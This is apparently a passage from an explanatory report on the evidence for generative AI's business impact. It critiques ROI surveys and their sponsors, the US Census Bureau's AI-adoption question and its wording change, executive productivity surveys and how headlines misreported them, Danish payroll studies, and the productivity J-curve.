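Wharton told respondents to answer "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". Most managers learn about returns this way, but it means that the 74 per cent who reported a positive return are a measure of opinion inside companies. Of the 801 respondents, 748 said that their organisation measured the return in some way. Only 46 per cent of those 748, or about 43 per cent of the whole sample, said that it tracked profits or losses specific to generative AI. So at least 30 per cent of all respondents reported a positive return without saying that their organisation tracked the profit or loss.

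Organisations most often measured employees' engagement or productivity, with clicks and hours of use as examples. These show that people use a tool, not that it earns a return. CFO Dive reported that three in four respondents "evaluating" their investments saw positive returns. That wording made the evidence sound firmer than it was, because Korst and Puntoni calculated the figure from all respondents, including those whose organisations did no measuring.

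Senior executives were also more likely than managers to report a positive return. In the Wharton survey, 81 per cent of vice-presidents and more senior executives did so, compared with 69 per cent of managers and directors, who were twice as likely as the executives to say it was too early to tell. The gap was wider in Snowflake's survey. According to PPC Land's *Ad and media firms beat every industry on gen AI ROI*, 75 per cent of top executives outside technology roles reported a positive return that their organisation had quantified, compared with 53 per cent of middle managers and senior specialists.

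Senior executives may be better informed because they see the accounts and the results of many departments. They may also have approved the spending and heard mostly good news from the people they funded. Middle managers know more about whether anyone uses the tool, but less about how it affects profits. We can't tell from either survey which group was right, but a polling firm could report a considerably higher success rate if it surveyed only vice-presidents.

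In 2025 McKinsey asked people at every level of organisations using AI how AI had affected profitability over the previous year. Thirty-six per cent said profitability had improved, 36 per cent reported no effect, 2 per cent said it had worsened and 26 per cent didn't know. Among those with an opinion, about half reported an improvement. So although 39 per cent reported an effect on earnings, it doesn't follow that AI had done nothing for the other 61 per cent.

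Better access to the accounts would solve only part of the problem, because the accounts don't show how a company would have performed without AI. Economists who survey executives about productivity face the same difficulty. Some respondents seem to have barely calculated their answers at all. In Google's survey, 39 per cent of the executives who reported higher productivity, or about 27 per cent of all respondents, said that generative AI had at least doubled it. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of these companies had doubled what each employee produces when only 40 per cent had gained any revenue from the technology.

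### Who paid for the surveys

Snowflake sells a platform on which companies store data and run AI. Its 92 per cent figure applies to early adopters, and its respondents all influence what their organisations buy. The previous edition shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Snowflake's *Research* describes a survey of more than 3,300 organisations, from which the company selected 1,900 early adopters. Of these, 92 per cent also said their AI investments were already paying for themselves, although Snowflake reports that only two-thirds of respondents were quantifying the return. If none of the excluded organisations had gained anything, about 53 per cent of all the organisations surveyed would have had a positive return.

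In its 2026 press release, Snowflake cites the NANDA report among studies that "claim that AI pilots fail to deliver value" and says its own research "tells a different story". The two figures are flawed in opposite ways, since the NANDA report's 95 per cent included organisations that had never run a pilot and Snowflake's 92 per cent covered only early adopters. Snowflake also names the state of companies' data as the main obstacle to AI, which is the problem its products are meant to solve. A research director at Omdia, which conducted the survey with Snowflake, adds in the release that Snowflake is "well positioned" to help.

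Consulting firms, by contrast, do best if clients believe that AI can be very profitable but that most companies need help to profit from it. A survey in which a few companies report high returns and most report low ones supports both beliefs. PwC's chairman said the gap between the two groups "will widen quickly for those that don't act". McKinsey lists the practices that distinguish the 6 per cent it calls "high performers", and Gartner's release advertises its conferences and paid research.

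A research centre at Wharton sponsored the school's survey, but the survey's authors also had commercial ties. Jeremy Korst is a partner at GBK Collective, founded an AI consultancy, and advises and invests in startups. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor, co-directs the sponsoring centre. None of this shows that anyone altered an answer. Sponsors can influence a result more easily, for example by choosing whom to ask and which of 50 percentages to put in the title.

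A company with a financial interest in AI doesn't always hide bad news about it. The chipmaker AMD, which profits when companies buy AI hardware, hosts a reprint of S&P Global's January 2025 report, whose title includes the words "mixed outcomes."

### How far the surveys agree

People who doubt the high success rates can point out that several organisations, using different respondents and methods, all found large gains to be uncommon. In both years, about 6 per cent of McKinsey's respondents attributed a large share of earnings to AI. PwC found that 12 per cent of companies had both higher revenue and lower costs, and nearly half of S&P Global's respondents using generative AI reported no strong benefit on any goal. McKinsey and PwC probably want to sell more AI advice, so they had little reason to understate AI's benefits.

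The surveys do agree, but less closely than they seem to. PwC's 12 per cent could include companies whose revenue rose and costs fell only slightly, and S&P Global's "strong" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount. The two McKinsey results aren't fully independent, since 552 people answered both surveys. All of the surveys rely on what respondents believed about their own organisations, so an error shared by respondents would affect every survey. If executives overlook many small savings, for example, all the surveys will understate the total.

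The samples probably overrepresent people interested in AI, who are more likely to answer a survey about it. McKinsey's 2026 high performers were 92 of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations regularly used AI, or about 6 per cent. Among all companies, including those that don't use AI, the share with a large effect on earnings was probably lower.

The McKinsey results also give the best evidence on change over time. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the share of AI-using organisations that were expanding AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 per cent, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings stayed about the same. The headline of ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* doesn't fit this flat result, though the article quotes a McKinsey partner on the gap between individual and company gains. In Google Cloud's 2026 survey of more than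 2,400 executives, 84 per cent said they were seeing increasing financial returns. Both surveys could be right if companies that already gained from AI were gaining more, while few others started to gain.

Large effects on earnings would be rare even if most AI projects paid well, because companies spend little on AI compared with what they earn. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue and $200 million in earnings spent $5 million on generative AI. Nearly two-thirds of the companies in Wharton's survey budgeted at least that much. If the company made a return of 100 per cent, its earnings would rise by $5 million, or 2.5 per cent. It would need a return of about 200 per cent to reach McKinsey's threshold of 5 per cent.

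## The US Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI

The consulting firms and software sellers behind those surveys could choose whom to ask. The US Census Bureau draws its sample from a register of the country's businesses, surveys far more of them, and publishes its methods and margins of error. Allen considers its survey the best source for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI. Even so, in September 2025 many people took its results as a sign that large companies were retreating from AI. Ten weeks later the official adoption rate almost doubled, mainly because the Bureau had changed a few words in a question.

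### How the survey works

The rate comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a short questionnaire that has covered AI since September 2023. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau selects a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees each year, leaving out farms, railways, government bodies and a few other groups. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets a request every 12 weeks.

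The survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer it. In 2024 the Census Bureau expected a response rate of at least 30 per cent. But when it added a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, only around 10 per cent of businesses responded (about 117,000), according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

The Bureau corrects for this by grouping businesses by state, industry and number of employees, and giving more weight to replies from groups that reply less often. If small builders in Texas rarely reply, for example, each of their replies counts for more. But the weighting can't correct for a difference in reply rates between the small Texan builders that use AI and those that don't. With nine in ten businesses not replying, this bias could be larger than the sampling error, and nobody knows whether it makes AI use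 look too high or too low.

Sampling error is small for the national rate. Each survey gets about 20,000 responses, so for a rate of 18 per cent, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way. Weighting widens that margin somewhat. The Bureau publishes standard errors with its estimates.

Businesses can also answer "do not know", as about 10 to 11 per cent did in late 2025. The Bureau keeps these businesses in the denominator, which lowers the rate as much as counting them as non-users would. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census figures, 27.6 per cent of healthcare and social assistance businesses reported using AI in late September 2026 and 63.0 per cent reported not using it. Excluding the other 9.4 per cent, who presumably didn't know, would have raised the rate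 to 30.5 per cent.

### A few words in the question

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose accountant used AI to chase unpaid invoices could reasonably answer no. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions".

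The Bureau had interviewed respondents and found that the old question confused them, according to its explanation quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some businesses didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services, so they thought the question didn't apply. Others answered no, then mentioned in the interview that they used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, had criticised the question for months. It also reports that a Census economist opposed changing the question because the Bureau would lose the ability to track growth since 2023.

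Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The first survey with the new wording gave 17.3 per cent. Some of that jump could be real growth, because a government shutdown had interrupted the survey and left six weeks between the last old result and the first new one. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that the rate had been rising by 4.4 percentage points a year, which would add half a point in six weeks. The wording therefore accounts for almost seven points, nearly all of the jump. Giving each version to half of a panel would have produced a firmer estimate.

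The effect differed by industry. Allen calculates that the measured rate rose by 159 per cent in manufacturing but by only 47 per cent in professional services, which include law and accountancy. The old question asked about AI used to produce goods or services, so a law firm that drafts contracts with AI could already answer yes. A factory is more likely to use AI in the office, which the old question did not cover. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses using AI most often used it in sales and marketing, and that production was among the functions where they used it least.

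Comparing the 2023 rate of 3.7 per cent with the current one would exaggerate growth, because part of the increase comes from the change in the question's wording. Under the new wording alone, the rate still rose substantially, from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Businesses had predicted much of this rise. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and by July 2026 almost exactly that share were. EIG, an American policy research group, found that such expectations had also predicted AI use well under the old wording.

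The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, when it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" because of an executive order on the government's terminology. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) wondered whether the new wording would affect the results. So far it seems to have made little difference. The rate fell to 24.2 per cent in the first survey with the new name, then rose to 25.0 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November. Chance could produce changes of about that size between two surveys.

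### The chart of large firms

Willison was updating a chart that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, had first published on 7 September 2025, less than three weeks after the fall in technology shares that some people blamed on the NANDA report. Slok's short post, *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, plotted answers to the old Census question by size of firm. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the rate had fallen from 14 to 12 per cent since June, according to Gizmodo, while it had risen slightly among smaller companies.

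Slok called this both a decline and a "slowdown", although a slowdown would mean only that use was growing more slowly. Holmes, in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing*, reported a fall "across American businesses", although the rate for all firms was still trending upward and stood at 9.7 per cent in early August (Anthropic, 2025). Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, listed the Census figures among the signs that the bubble might be about to burst. Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, shared the chart and concluded that "trillions in AI cap ex" (investment in data centres and equipment) "should probably be reconsidered". ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quotes Gupta but calls the decline small and perhaps temporary.

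Fortune (2025) reported that AI use among large firms rose from 3.7 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, but these appear to be the rates for all firms. The rate for large firms was close to 14 per cent at the time.

The result for large firms is less precise than Slok's post makes it sound. The post describes a biweekly survey of 1.2 million firms, but only about 20,000 answer in any two weeks. Allen's figures show that 2.2 per cent of those, or about 440 firms, have 250 or more employees. For a rate near 13 per cent, that gives a margin of error of about three points either way, so a single survey could not reliably detect a fall of two points.

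Slok reduced the noise by averaging six surveys at a time, a sensible choice because it covers each of the six panels once. Each average represents about 2,600 answers from large firms, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The margin for the difference between two separate averages is about 1.8 points, and weighting would widen it. A fall of two points is therefore close to what chance alone could produce. The note under the chart mentions the averaging but gives no margin of error.

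The Bureau also publishes results for seven groups of firms, divided by size, and people tend to talk about whichever group's figure has moved most. Even if AI use had not changed in any group, there would be a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one figure moved by more than its 95 per cent margin of error, assuming the groups' errors were independent.

Chance may not explain the whole fall, however, and some real weakening is quite possible. In Willison's earlier version of the chart, the peak came in July and the low point in August. Averages that close together share some of the same surveys, which makes a two-point fall harder to explain by sampling noise. Allen also found that growth slowed in several large industries around the second quarter.

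Even a real fall in the rate wouldn't show that particular companies had stopped using AI. The Bureau replaced its whole sample on 14 July 2025, in the middle of the period that worried people. Slok's latest averages therefore combined answers from the old and new samples, while the earlier answers he compared them with came only from the old one. A more direct test would have followed the same large firms and counted how many changed their answer from yes to no.

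The old question ran for about another month, and the average for large firms stayed at around 12 or 13 per cent. Under the new wording, the figure was about 30 per cent by February 2026 and 40.7 per cent by early October. The change of wording explains why the new series starts so much higher, but not why it rose about ten points in eight months, which is far too large a rise to be chance. Because the old series ended, a brief dip in large firms' use of AI for production can't be ruled out, but there was no lasting retreat from AI among large companies.

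### Why the share of firms can be low

Large firms matter to the economy out of proportion to their number. Suppose an economy has 90 small firms with 10 employees each and 10 large firms with 500 each, for a total of 5,900 workers. Nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI. The table shows what happens if two more firms adopt it.

| | Share of firms using AI | Share of workers employed by those firms |
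|---|---|---|
| At the start | 17% | 69% (4,090 workers) |
| Two more small firms adopt | 19% | 70% (4,110 workers) |
| Two more large firms adopt | 19% | 86% (5,090 workers) |

A headline that only 17 per cent of firms use AI would be true at the start, even though those firms employ more than two-thirds of workers. The share of firms using AI rises equally in both cases, although adoption by the two large firms affects 50 times as many workers. If half the staff at each adopting firm used AI, about 35 per cent of workers would be using it at the start.

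According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 per cent of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. The share of workers at firms using AI was not higher because most of these large firms reported no use.

### Executives, workers, payments and Europe

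Other organisations and researchers also measure AI adoption. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey workers, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys enterprises. Ramp looks at what companies pay for, using the payments that pass through its cards and software.

| Measure | Who is in the denominator | What counts as use | Date | Rate |
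|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census | Firms with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| US Census, weighted by employment | Workers at those firms | The same, counting all of an adopting firm's staff | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | US workers | The worker uses generative AI for the job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Workers at US firms | The firm uses any of seven kinds of AI technology | November 2025 | 78% |
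| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | Any payment for AI in the month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Eurostat | EU enterprises with at least 10 employees | Any of several listed AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |

The Census Bureau found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025, while the Atlanta Fed found that 78 per cent did. Allen attributes a considerable share of this gap to the different mix of large and small firms. But weighting the Bureau's figures by employment raises its rate for that winter only to 32 per cent, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Most of the rest must come from differences in who answered and what they counted as AI. The Atlanta Fed's 1,032 respondents were executives, who chose from a list that included robotics and self-driving vehicles as well as language models. Such a list can remind people of uses they would not think of when asked a general question. For language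 models alone, the Atlanta Fed's rate was 54 per cent.

The Census result is even harder to reconcile with the worker survey. If 41 per cent of workers use generative AI for their jobs, the firms where anyone does so must employ at least 41 per cent of workers, and should employ many more, because most such firms will also have staff who don't use it. Yet in the Census survey, firms whose workers use AI for their tasks employ just 41 per cent of workers. The two surveys cover slightly different populations, and the worker question, unlike the Census one, has no two-week limit. But 35 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, so the time limit can't explain much of the discrepancy.

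The person who fills in the Census form may not know whether colleagues use AI, especially if they use it through personal accounts, as many workers in the NANDA interviews did. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report so much AI use. But the Bureau's respondents are not necessarily executives, and a tenth of them don't know whether their firm uses AI. The 41 per cent of workers also includes many occasional users, since only 12 per cent had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

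Ramp's newest rate, from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), is more than twice the Census rate. It is a share of Ramp's more than 85,000 customers, but Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) labelled an earlier figure a share of "U.S. businesses". The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) made the same mistake, stating that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. When Ramp (2025) introduced its index, it acknowledged the "fair criticism" that companies choosing its software might be keener on AI than others.

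Size and industry don't explain the gap between Ramp's figures and the Census Bureau's. In September 2026, half of Ramp's small-business customers paid for AI, while less than a quarter of small firms told the Census Bureau they used it at all. In the information sector, which includes software companies, Ramp's rate was 80 per cent, while the Census rate had been about 40 per cent in the spring. Either Ramp's customers differ from other firms of the same size and industry, or Census respondents overlook AI that their firms pay for, and probably both are true. Ramp was right that the old Census question missed a lot of use, but the new wording narrowed the gap of more than 30 points by only about seven.

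Payment is also an imperfect measure of use. Ramp's data leave out free chatbots, employees' personal accounts and some AI included in other software, but include subscriptions that nobody uses. Spending is very concentrated. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent about $16 per employee in October 2026, while the median firm in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

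Eurostat's rate of AI use can't be fairly compared with the Census Bureau's, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees and asks about a list of technologies. Eurostat's rate rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is about twice the 9.7 per cent that the Census Bureau measured in August 2025, but only slightly above the 18 per cent it measured that December.

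In Europe, industries where many enterprises say they use AI also tend to be those where many workers say they do. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares the two rates across 303 combinations of industry and country and finds a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But a correlation can't show that either rate is accurate. It would be 1 even if the share of workers using AI were exactly double the share of enterprises in every industry and country.

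## Surveys in which executives report no effect on productivity

The Atlanta Fed survey that found 78 per cent of US workers were at firms using AI also asked executives how AI had affected their firms' productivity, and 91 per cent of responses were "no impact". The survey is one of four behind *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation. Headlines in countries including India and Poland have since reported that nine in ten firms or executives see no benefit from AI. Most executives in the survey did say that AI had not yet changed their firms' productivity, but on average they expected it to do so within three years.

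### What the executives answered

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms the same questions. The American and British panels recruit members by telephone, confirm their jobs and do not pay them. This is an advantage over paid online surveys of executives, in which as many as 80 per cent of respondents can be impostors.

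| | Firms using AI | No effect on productivity in past three years | No effect on employment in past three years | Expected productivity gain over next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 89% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 95% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 81% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | over 90% | 1.4% |

The survey defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee. Executives could say that AI had raised it, lowered it or had no impact, and whether any change was more or less than 5 per cent. Yotzov and colleagues counted each small change as 2.5 per cent and each large one as 7.5 per cent. The average was a gain of 0.29 per cent over three years, about the same as if 11 per cent of firms had gained 2.5 per cent each and the rest nothing. "Nine in ten report no effect" and "AI has raised productivity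 by 0.3 per cent" are therefore summaries of the same answers.

The 89 per cent reporting no effect is a share of all firms, including the 31 per cent that don't use AI. If every non-user answered "no impact", the 11 per cent reporting an effect were all users, so about 16 per cent of users had noticed one. Answers are weighted by employment in every country but Australia, so the 89 per cent is not quite a share of executives. Australia counts each firm equally, which may partly explain why it has the lowest AI use and the most reported effects.

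The question about the past three years also suited many firms poorly because they had adopted AI only recently. In Britain, the only country with an earlier survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent between the spring and winter of 2025, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

Yotzov and colleagues support the quality of their data with charts in which the American and British panels closely follow official figures on growth and employment over ten years. But they first adjusted the panel data to have the same average and variability as the official figures, so the charts show that the panels rise and fall at the right times, but not whether their levels are right. The charts also cannot be used to check the answers about AI, which depend on each executive's guess at what would have happened without it. In a parallel survey of about 3,000 US workers,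 employees reported a larger productivity gain from AI over the past three years than the executives did.

### The forecast that headlines left out

The economists who ran the survey titled their article about it "Firms predict an AI productivity boom is coming". Five months later, Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) used the same data to convey the opposite message. The article, by the business researcher Mark Ma, presents the result as an Atlanta Fed finding without the firms' forecast beside it. The article is about layoffs, which he argues turn employees against AI and so cancel its benefits.

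Later headlines changed the result further. Four days after Ma's article, the Chinese technology site IT之家 published *九成美企高管称过去三年AI未影响就业，且“完全未影响”生产力* (2026), which credits the American site Futurism. The headline attributes the answers to executives of *US* companies and says AI had "not affected productivity at all". On the same day, the Polish site Spider's Web published *Szefowie przyznają, że AI nie zwiększa produktywności. I dalej tną etaty* (2026), whose headline says that bosses admit AI doesn't increase productivity and keep cutting jobs anyway.

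People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* added the word "measurable", which isn't in the survey question. The word suggests that the firms had tried to measure an effect, but an executive whose firm had measured nothing could also answer "no impact". The same word appears in a July article by 高 (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* ("Why have hundreds of billions of dollars for AI failed to raise productivity?"). The article puts the share seeing no effect at over 80 per cent, the wording of an earlier abstract of *Firm Data on AI*, and also cites the NANDA report's 95 per cent. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary for general readers, covers both past and expected effects.

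On average, the surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over three years, while reducing employment by 0.7 per cent. A reader who sees only their answers about the past will probably conclude that they think AI has failed. Journalists still have a reasonable case for leading with those answers, since executives know more about the past than about the future.

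The gains executives expected are too small to call a boom. The forecast gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, and 60 per cent of firms expected no change. German and Australian executives expected about 0.3 per cent a year. Only the gain forecast by American executives, about three-quarters of a percentage point a year, would clearly stand out in national statistics.

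Executives have a fair record of forecasting sales. Yotzov and colleagues compare past forecasts of sales growth with actual growth a year later, and describe the two as closely matched. In one of their charts, a firm that expected ten percentage points more growth than another got about five points more on average. But executives regularly forecast sales a year ahead, whereas they have had no practice at forecasting AI's effect three years ahead.

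Another survey of executives found larger gains. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 senior finance executives at US firms how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then calculated the productivity gain that the answers implied. It was about 0.6 per cent for 2025 alone, twice what the four-country survey found for three years, and the executives expected 1.8 per cent for 2026. When asked directly about productivity, the executives reported larger gains than their answers on revenue and employment implied. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference to delayed sales and to improvements in quality that revenue doesn't yet reflect. Wishful thinking would produce the same difference, and the survey provides no way to determine which explanation is right.

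### Danish payroll records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard, two economists working with Denmark's statistical office, combined a survey on who used AI chatbots with official monthly records of those people's earnings and working hours. This let them study AI's effects without relying on anyone's impressions. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 workers to take the survey and received about 25,000 complete responses, from 7,000 workplaces.

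Humlum and Vestergaard used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in non-users' pay from the change in users' pay, as in the comparison of the insurer's two offices. This method assumes that both groups' pay would have grown equally without chatbots, so the researchers checked whether it had grown equally before November 2022.

In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4 per cent more. But the users had also earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the 2024 gap alone doesn't show that chatbots raised earnings. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Changes in total hours were also similar at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't.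 There was no detectable effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

The study measures earnings and hours, not productivity. Its records of firms' finances end in 2022, so it can't show whether chatbot users produced more. If a chatbot raised a worker's output by 2.5 per cent and the employer passed on a third of that in pay, the worker's pay would rise by about 0.8 per cent, well inside the range the study can't rule out. The study also can't detect an effect that reached users and non-users equally, although almost all the non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

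The range has widened since the first version of the study, which appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. That version ruled out average effects above 1 per cent, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by FlowingData (2025). The interpretation has changed too. An abstract under the same title, which gives the limit as 2 per cent, says the findings "challenge narratives of imminent disruption". The March 2026 version instead presents unchanged pay as masking a rapid reorganisation of work.

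About 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one. But new tasks don't necessarily make a workplace more productive. A teacher who spends an hour a week looking for AI-written essays has more work because of AI, and the pupils may have learned less.

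A later Danish study did find a large change. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Denmark's central bank followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), they estimate that by late 2025 these firms' employment was about 11 per cent below the path it had been on, relative to similar firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. (The paper's front page says AI adopters "reduced employment growth by 11 per cent", which would be a far smaller change, such as from 2 per cent a year to 1.8.)

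The longer period can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because Bonin and colleagues already found a gap of 6 per cent after two years, about when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The studies also define adopters differently. Bonin and colleagues count firms that reported any AI use in 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard count workplaces where staff said in 2024 that their employer encouraged chatbots. Bonin and colleagues also project each firm's growth in 2021 and 2022 forward for three years. If firms that were booming after the pandemic were more likely to try AI, their return to normal growth would look like an effect of AI. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Even if it did, productivity rose only if the firms kept up their output with fewer people.

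### How a gain can go unnoticed

A third of workers might plausibly use AI, each saving 5 per cent of their working hours. In the worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 35 per cent had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Experiments in real workplaces mostly find productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent on particular tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A worker who becomes 25 per cent more productive at a task finishes it in 20 per cent less time. If such tasks fill a quarter of the week, the worker saves 5 per cent of their hours.

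Suppose also that only half of the saved time becomes extra output, and that the gain builds up over three years. Productivity then rises by

⅓ × 5% × ½ ≈ 0.83%

over three years, or about 0.28 per cent a year. "Half" is the least certain of these numbers, but something is usually lost between the task and the finished product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms whose programmers had adopted AI tools. The programmers wrote code more productively, but the firms' output of software didn't rise in proportion. With AI agents, the extra code piled up in front of the colleagues who had to review it.

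At the insurance company with 400 employees and $200 million in revenue, a gain of 0.83 per cent would raise revenue per employee from $500,000 to about $504,200 over three years. A change in premiums or one large new customer would change that figure far more. An executive answering the four-country survey could truthfully choose either "no impact" or "a small increase". If every firm had this gain and every executive chose "no impact", the survey would record zero. If they all chose "a small increase", it would record 2.5 per cent, three times the true gain.

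Researchers with company accounts would struggle too. Suppose sales per employee over three years vary between similar firms with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher who compares firms with and without AI needs *n* firms in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / *δ*²

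For a *δ* of 0.83, that is about 9,000 firms in each group, three times the size of the whole four-country survey. If the gain were twice as large, about 2,300 in each group would be enough. Bonin and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts instead of monthly payroll records, and got a confidence interval of about −8 to +5 per cent.

None of this is evidence that the gain exists, because a survey or study that can't detect an effect of 0.8 per cent can't distinguish that effect from zero. But the results are evidence against large effects. If AI had raised sales per employee by 10 per cent at most of the firms that use it, many more than 11 per cent of executives would have noticed.

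### The J-curve and its excuses

Economists who expect the gains to come later often appeal to the *productivity J-curve*, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A company that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. Official statistics count the hours spent on this as work, but they mostly don't count the improved procedures as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when the company benefits from the new procedures without having to develop them again. A graph of this pattern resembles the letter J.

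This could happen to the insurer if it rebuilt its claims process around AI. Suppose each employee doing regular work brings in $500,000 a year under the old process.

| | Employees redesigning the process | Gain from the new process | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | none | $500,000 |
| Year 1 | 16 | none | $480,000 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 2% | $499,800 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 6% | $530,000 |

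An executive surveyed in the second year would correctly report no change in revenue per employee, a year before a gain of 6 per cent. An executive at a company whose new process was never going to work would give the same answer. People who use the J-curve to defend AI can therefore explain away any disappointing result unless they specify when the gains should appear and how large they should be.

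Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the four-country survey, said that major technologies usually need ten years or more to affect the whole economy. He said that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on it in their first five years. All of these technologies eventually succeeded, but one that never raised productivity would also have had no effect in its first five years, so the lack of an effect now doesn't favour either outcome. Waiting ten years from ChatGPT's release would also delay any test until November 2032.

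Researchers can check some of the J-curve's predictions sooner. If companies are in the dip, some should report that AI has lowered their sales per employee. But in all four countries in the executive survey, more firms reported gains than losses, and the finance executives' answers implied a gain for 2025. Some dips may be too small for executives to notice, but then the investment behind them is probably small too.

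Companies in the dip of a J-curve should also be spending heavily on reorganisation. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms spend little on AI per employee, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Their spending figures leave out the time staff spend redesigning their work, and in Denmark about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace. But as recently as November 2026, executives told Peck (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026) that most companies had given workers access to AI without working out what to do next. If the executives are right, many companies haven't started the reorganisation that is supposed to produce the gains, and it is too early to say that they are in a J-curve.

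National data for 2026 don't show whether the upward part of the J has begun. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the rise came before generative AI had spread and that AI's own effect still appears small. They completed most of the analysis in June. Ma's Fortune article mentions remote work and downsizing at technology companies as likelier causes. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but that shows only what they credit. The national figure could include an AI effect of 0.28 points a year that no one could isolate.

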